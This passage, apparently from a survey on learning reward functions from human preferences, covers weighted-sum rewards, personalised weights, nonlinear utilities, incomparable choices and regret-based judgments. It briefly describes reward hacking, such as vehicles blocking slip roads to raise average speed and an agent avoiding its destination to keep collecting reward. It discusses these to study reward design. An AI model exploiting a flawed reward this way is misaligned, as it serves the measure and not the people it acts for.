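| Features | All preferences reversed: new program | All preferences reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous ones reversed: new program | Unanimous ones reversed: Bradley–Terry |
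|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |

With 500 features or fewer, the Bradley–Terry weights reverse fewer of the unanimous preferences than the program's weights do, probably because they account for the size of each vote, while the program treats a vote of 3 to 2 like one of 5 to 0. The Bradley–Terry optimiser stopped after at most 100 steps, which may have made its fit worse.

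Nasipuri and colleagues don't report results for statements that were left out of the fit. The main reason for keeping the weighted sum is to score new options, and the experiment doesn't test how well it does that.

### Separate weights for each person

Another approach is to keep each person's preferences separate. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) considers a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. A language model that always gives the majority's response disappoints 49% of users every time. If it instead gives each response as often as users prefer it, it disappoints everyone about half the time. A model that adapts its response to the user can do better than either.

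Barreto and colleagues give each person their own weights over shared features, which a neural network learns from comparisons labelled by respondent. Shao and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2023, but their features were known in advance. For a new user, Barreto and colleagues keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression. *FaST* (2025) also learns only the weights, on top of fixed scores for each feature.

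In tests on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the reward to a new user. With 10 comparisons, the reward predicted about 70% of choices correctly. When the network had learned its features without distinguishing between people, fitting new weights to those features was no better than using a single shared reward.

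Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the error on new data can differ from the error in training. With a fixed number of people, the bound stays above zero however many answers each person gives. For a fixed total number of answers, it is lowest when every answer comes from a different person. But one answer reveals very little about that person's weights, so a designer has to balance the number of people against the number of answers from each.

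Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, choose the questions for each new user and need 10 to 20 of them. In a test, real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This doesn't by itself show that each user's own weights mattered, since responses tuned to what most people like might also have beaten the default.

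Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate these two explanations. They write each person's weights as a shared part plus an individual part, fit both, and then set the individual part to zero. They used data from 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a large set of comparisons between chatbot responses. The full model predicted 67% of new choices, against 64% for the reward model it started from. Setting the individual parts to zero changed the full model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, individual weights fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and fitting them to more comparisons brought no gain over the shared weights. Individual weights also gave no benefit on a second dataset, PRISM.

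The same study found that LoRe, an earlier method with individual weights, predicted choices less well than the reward model it started from. LoRe's published figures were higher, but its developers said in private correspondence that a preprocessing bug had affected those figures.

The method can find individual differences when they are strong. On simulated people designed to have opposing tastes, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another person's did. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real differences may be weaker or take a form that their features don't capture. The features came from a reward model that doesn't distinguish between people, the kind that gave Barreto and colleagues no improvement. Still, the best evidence for individual weights comes from these simulated people.

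Estimating each person's weights separately from a few answers also brings back the problem of relying on a single point estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying on point estimates and for fitting each user in isolation. It instead models the uncertainty in each user's weights.

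When a network learns the features, the weights also no longer describe trade-offs between known quantities. Training can mix the features and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any reward. A designer can compare two people's rewards, but can't conclude from a single weight that one of them cares more about a quality such as brevity.

### Decisions that affect everyone

Separate weights for each person work for a chatbot or a route planner, which can give each user a different result. But with lockdown rules or traffic control, the same decision applies to everyone, so the designer still has to combine people's preferences.

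Averaging the individual weights would respect unanimity but could override a majority. Suppose two travellers have weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and a third has (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Under the average weights, a minute is worth $0.58, so an agent using them would save 8 dollars instead of 10 minutes, although two of the three travellers would prefer to save the minutes. The place-by-place method would save the minutes, regardless of how much the third traveller cares about money.

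The average also depends on the scale of each person's weights. A Bradley–Terry fit gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, so averaging the fitted weights without first rescaling them gives those people more influence, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

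## Whether a weighted sum can express what people want

Nearly all of these methods assume that each person judges by a weighted sum. If someone doesn't, even their careful answers can contradict one another, and more answers or a better error model won't produce weights that describe their preferences.

### Constant prices and independent features

In a weighted sum, every unit of a feature has the same value, so the tenth minute saved counts as much as the first. The value of a gain on one feature also doesn't depend on the levels of the others, a property decision theorists call preferential independence.

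Suppose the traveller can work in a comfortable carriage but not on a hard seat. They would rather save 10 minutes than $5 on the hard seat, but would rather save the $5 in the comfortable carriage. Comfort is the same for both options in each question, so it cancels, and a weighted sum fits both answers only if a minute is worth exactly $0.50. A designer can check whether the value of time depends on comfort by asking the same time–money question at two levels of comfort.

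The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 what independence buys. If at least three features matter, preferences are continuous, and trade-offs among any group of features never depend on the rest, then some sum of separate value functions represents the preferences:

v₁(minutes) + v₂(dollars) + v₃(comfort).

With only two features, a further condition is necessary. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* turned such conditions into questions an analyst can ask a decision maker. But the result allows each v to be a curve, while a reward of the form w·φ also requires every v to be a straight line, which independence doesn't guarantee.

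*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) derives a similar result for respondents who sometimes err. Its main condition is that the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone. Combined with some general conditions on choice probabilities, this implies that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, where each score is a sum of one curve per feature. The Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights is the special case in which the curves are straight lines and the chance is a logistic function of the difference.

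### The balanced option

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, time saved and money saved, each running from 0 to 1. A traveller can choose (1, 0), which saves the most time but no money; (0, 1), which saves the most money but no time; or a balanced option, (0.4, 0.4). If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the balanced option always has a reward of 0.4. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme options always has a higher reward.

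Many people would still choose the balanced option, because they want some of each. Their two answers give the constraints

−0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂ ≥ 0 and 0.4w₁ − 0.6w₂ ≥ 0,

which add up to −0.2(w₁ + w₂) ≥ 0. The linear program is therefore infeasible, although the respondent has made no mistake. Slack doesn't solve the problem, because any weights it returns still rank an extreme option first. Maximum likelihood with non-negative weights of any size does worse. Its best fit sets both weights to zero, which describes this perfectly consistent person as someone who answers at random.

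A program that allows negative weights, like the one in EARS, would return two negative weights instead of reporting a conflict. These weights would mean that the traveller dislikes saving time and dislikes saving money.

One defence is that the agent could randomise. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than the balanced option on both features. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, use this property to build a full range of trade-offs by mixing a small set of policies. Randomising works for a commuter who cares only about monthly totals, but it doesn't help someone who makes the trip once and wants it to be reasonably fast and reasonably cheap.

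### Curves, segments and products

The more common defence is to put the curvature into the features. If the designer replaces each feature with its square root, the balanced option becomes (0.63, 0.63) and the extremes don't change. The balanced option then ranks first whenever both weights are below 0.63. The reward is still a weighted sum, and the linear program needs no change.

In reinforcement learning, though, the designer has to apply a nonlinear function, such as the square root, to the total rather than to the value at each step. If four steps save a minute each, the square roots of the individual savings add up to 4, but the square root of the total is 2. To reward the square root of the total, the designer must include the minutes saved so far in the agent's state and set each step's reward to the increase in the square root of that running total. In this example, the rewards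 then add up to 2.

The designer also has to know the right curve in advance. UTA, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982, learns the curve from the answers. It divides each feature's range into segments, treats the value at each breakpoint as an unknown, and interpolates linearly between breakpoints. The value of any option is then a linear function of the unknowns, so each answer is still a linear constraint. The requirement that more of a feature never counts as worse is also a linear constraint.

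One breakpoint at 0.4 is enough to make the balanced option score highest. Suppose the first 0.4 of each feature is worth 0.35 and the remaining 0.6 is worth 0.15. The balanced option is then worth 0.70 and each extreme is worth 0.50. This is the same as a weighted sum with four features instead of two, where "the first 0.4 of the time saving" and "any time saving beyond that" have separate weights.

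| Form of the reward, for three features | Unknown numbers | Can rank a balanced option first | Comfort can change the price of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3 | no | no |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 3 | yes | no |
| UTA with four segments per feature | 12 | yes | no |
| Weighted sum with a product for each pair of features | 6 | yes | yes |

The extra unknowns require more answers. Bisection needed 14 questions to find three weights to within 0.01. Twelve weights need 88, because there are eleven directions to search instead of two, and each takes eight halvings instead of seven. The extra halving is needed because small errors in more directions add up to a larger total error.

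UTA can't represent the traveller who works in comfortable carriages, because it assumes preferential independence. The designer could add the product of minutes and comfort as a feature. But ten features form 45 pairs, and some preferences depend on three features at once.

One of the pandemic rewards used to test EARS has both complications. Its penalty for strict rules grows with the stage to the power of 1.5, so the penalty at stage 4 is eight times that at stage 1. It also penalises tightening the rules when infections are low. This second penalty depends on two measurements together, so no sum of separate curves for infections and rule changes can reproduce it, and a designer has to think of adding it as a feature. In both of their tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recovered this reward less accurately than the version without that penalty. This is consistent with the feature being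 hard to find, but they didn't isolate the cause.

A weighted sum with a separate feature for every option can fit any ranking of a finite list, but its weights can't predict how people would rank a new option. The argument that linear rewards are generally sufficient, which Shi and Knox repeat, therefore amounts to claiming that a designer can find, before seeing the answers, a small set of features in which people's preferences are close to linear.

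### Learning a utility of unknown shape

Zintgraf and colleagues avoid choosing features or curves by modelling the respondent's utility as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. For each option, it gives an expected utility and a measure of uncertainty. Options with similar feature values have similar utilities, so an answer about one option also provides information about its neighbours. The respondent compares utilities with random error:

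A preferred to B if u(A) + error > u(B) + error,

where each error is a separate draw from a normal distribution. The only structural assumption is that more of each objective is better. To enforce it, the learner adds comparisons that nobody answers, in which every option loses to an imaginary one with the best value on each objective and beats one with the worst.

In the simulations, the learner's initial guess was either a utility of zero everywhere or an equally weighted sum. With five objectives, the weighted sum gave much better results after the first few questions. But when the learner kept it throughout, the results eventually fell below those from the zero guess, so Zintgraf and colleagues stop using it after five questions.

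These simulated users had curved utilities, but each utility was still a sum of one function per objective. The simulations therefore test how well the process learns curves but not whether it learns interactions between objectives.

They also compared pairwise questions with ranking, where the respondent inserts each new option into an ordered list. Ranking generally did best in simulation, and pairwise questions did worst. In a study with 50 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, people judged job offers by salary, days at home and length of probation, with one minute for each type of question. They answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 of the others, and every type led to offers of similar quality. Most participants preferred ranking. But they answered on behalf of a persona whose preferences the researchers had described, so the study did not measure the shape of people's own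 preferences.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the tool for a real decision. The researchers had simulated 256 traffic-signal settings and removed those that were no better than another on any of 11 objectives, which left 75. With ranking questions, both experts chose the same setting, one after 8 questions and the other after 12. With pairwise questions, they chose different settings, after 22 and 20 questions. Both considered the tool useful, but nobody could check whether either had found their best setting.

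In this approach, the agent calculates its policies before the respondent sees them. The learned utility scores a whole policy, so it doesn't directly provide the step-by-step reward that reinforcement learning needs. It also gives no fixed exchange rates that a respondent could check.

### When the respondent declines to choose

Even a Gaussian process assumes that the respondent can rank every pair. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let respondents answer that two options are incomparable. Researchers usually discard such pairs. Drago and colleagues instead treat the answer as evidence that objectives conflict, following the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that declining to choose can be rational.

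More answers may settle a contested pair, but if the respondent considers the two options incomparable, there may be no order to discover. Incomparability also differs from a tie, because a small improvement to one option would break a tie but needn't settle a choice between a faster option and a safer one.

Their model gives the respondent a separate utility for each of d objectives. Each possible answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the differences in utility between the options are δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the scores are

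- first option preferred: half the sum of the differences
- second option preferred: minus half that sum
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences) + β

The standard deviation is large when one option is much better on one objective and much worse on another. With two objectives, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the probabilities are:

| Advantage of the first option in speed and safety | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal | Incomparable |
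|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 and −1 | 12% | 2% | 12% | 74% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

Fitting this model is harder than fitting Bradley–Terry. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can both behave sensibly for extreme differences and have a convex loss. Roughly, "incomparable" has to be the most likely answer when one option is much faster and less safe than the other, whichever option that is. When the options are equal, which is the midpoint between those two extremes, "incomparable" must be less likely than "equal". The loss for "incomparable" would then be low at both extremes and higher in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function. Without a convex loss, an optimiser may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

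With this model, the agent also learns a set of behaviours that no other behaviour beats on every objective, and somebody still has to choose among them. This is a good outcome if the respondent really has no exchange rate between speed and safety. But if they just found the question tiring, the learner loses information that a forced choice might have revealed.

### Missing and redundant features

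Leaving out a feature can distort the learned weights even if the respondent's preferences fit a weighted sum exactly. Suppose a train traveller values a minute saved at $1 and considers each change of train as bad as losing $6, but the designer hasn't included changes as a feature. If every journey that saves 10 minutes also requires an extra change, the traveller will pay only $4 for it, and the learned value of a minute will be $0.40. That estimate predicts choices well on this network but badly on a network where the fast trains are direct.

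If two features are redundant, meaning that they always rise and fall together in the compared behaviour, the answers determine only their combined weight. This does no harm until the agent finds behaviour that changes one feature without the other.

Shi and Knox try to prevent both problems before anyone answers a question. If a basic aim has no measurable variable, the designer splits it into more concrete parts. If the agent could raise a variable without serving the aim behind it, the designer adds other variables that are hard to manipulate all at once.

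The designer then removes redundancy with a diagram of causes and effects. Selecting a variable carries a penalty, such as the effort of measuring it. A variable is covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose trip duration and fuel use both depend only on distance and average speed, and the penalties are 3 for duration, 2 for fuel use, and 1 each for distance and speed. Selecting distance and speed covers all four variables for a total penalty of 2, while selecting duration and fuel use directly would total 5. Shi and Knox convert the general problem into finding the set of points with the lowest total penalty that cuts every path from the root causes to the variables of interest, for which fast algorithms exist.

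Distance and speed determine a trip's duration, but duration is not a linear function of them. On a 30-kilometre trip, slowing from 60 to 45 kilometres an hour adds 10 minutes, and slowing from 45 to 30 adds another 20. If every minute has the same value, the value of a kilometre per hour changes with speed, so a weighted sum of distance and speed can't replace a weight on duration. The designer would have to calculate duration from distance and speed and use it as the feature.

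EARS has a language model choose the features by playing two roles, a stakeholder and a facilitator. In a conversation that follows a fixed sequence of prompts, the two roles propose objectives that different people might have, discard those that the simulator's measurements can't capture, and write a Python function for each of the rest. The stakeholder also estimates each feature's range at a single step, and a separate call converts this into a range for the whole trajectory. Nobody sets the number of features in advance. Because one model plays both roles, it may overlook the same objectives in both.

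Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the much poorer results with raw measurements to the number of irrelevant ones. The pandemic simulator has 312 and the insulin simulator 96, and the learner uses its questions on measurements that the true reward ignores. But the designed features may also have captured some of the curvature, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from that rather than from having fewer features.

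A designer who can't list every feature could keep an imperfect reward and learn what is missing. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a neural-network correction to a hand-written reward and fit the correction to comparisons. Their loss function lowers the reward of rejected behaviour more readily than it raises the reward of preferred behaviour, because hand-written rewards often fail by scoring something bad too highly. For example, a reward for average traffic speed can lead vehicles to block the slip roads. On benchmarks with such flaws, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The repaired reward is no longer a weighted sum of named features, so the designer can't read exchange rates from it.

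### Judging the behaviour or its prospects

People may also consider more than the features of what they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied comparisons between short segments of behaviour. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and one segment shows a vehicle moving two steps towards its destination and another shows it moving two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first.

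Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret. When actions have certain outcomes, this is

regret = best reward available from the start − (reward collected + best reward available from the end).

The vehicle that moves towards its destination has zero regret, because it could not have done better. The other vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

They tested this with a game about driving a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants learned the rewards as sums of money, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and practised driving. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

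| Model of the answers | Average loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits people's answers better, though neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the learner had only about 20 to 90 preferences. With several hundred, both models always did. Because participants had learned the rewards beforehand, the study shows how people apply a known additive reward, not whether their own preferences are additive.

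If people do judge by regret, an answer no longer defines a half-space of weights. The best continuation from the end of a segment depends on the weights, because someone who values time would continue by taxi and someone who values money would take the bus. The weights that agree with an answer may then form a region that isn't convex, and the linear program no longer applies. A learner that still fits summed rewards will attribute the value of what can follow a segment to the steps within it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this error.

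Comparing segments of equal length has another drawback for a learner that assumes summed reward. A constant reward per step changes both segments' totals by the same amount, so the learner can't tell from the answers whether that constant should be positive or negative. If it wrongly makes the constant positive, the agent may avoid its destination forever to keep collecting reward.

Comparing whole trajectories avoids most of these problems. If both options start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the two models make identical predictions. The journeys in the travel example meet these conditions. When chance is involved, the models still differ, because someone who judges by regret would not praise buying a lottery ticket that happened to win.

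It isn't certain that people generally judge by regret. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to know how good each action is compared with the best one, and proposes a model in between. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that steer people towards one way of answering or the other. A designer may therefore be able to get answers that suit the algorithm by changing the instructions, as long as people still express what they want.

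### Rules of thumb in kidney allocation

The most direct comparison of weighted sums with other ways of deciding concerns the moral question of which of two patients should receive a kidney. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people made three such choices and explained their reasons. According to Cousins and colleagues, many participants used thresholds, such as whether a patient had any dependents, regardless of how many. Others tallied the features that favoured each patient.

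A threshold fits into a weighted sum if the designer replaces the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature. Tallying doesn't always fit. Someone who tallied the tunnel, bridge and ferry routes from the voting example would get the same cycle as the voters. No reward can match that cycle, including the sums of curves that Cousins and colleagues derive, although they cite tallying as one of the rules their approach should accommodate.

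Their model learns a curve for each feature and can let one feature change the curves of the others. They fitted it separately to each person in two existing datasets, with 15 and 40 participants, and to five simulated people who followed rules of thumb. The real participants had compared patients described by four or five features, including years of life gained, dependents and alcohol use. They trained each model on 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits.

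| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Curves with one possible interaction | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The curves helped with simulated people known to use rules, but barely with real people. Cousins and colleagues also describe one participant for whom years of life gained seemed to matter only if the patient had no dependents. This clearly violates preferential independence, yet the more flexible model predicted 78% of that person's choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%, a difference within the variation between splits.

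A weighted sum can predict most of a person's choices even if they don't describe their reasoning that way. This is reassuring if new choices resemble the old ones, but an agent that maximises the reward will look for unusual options, where a small error in the reward's shape can matter more. For example, if a person cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, a weighted sum fitted to patients with none, one or two may predict nearly all their answers. But it would give a patient with eight dependents a large advantage over a patient with one, which the person never intended.
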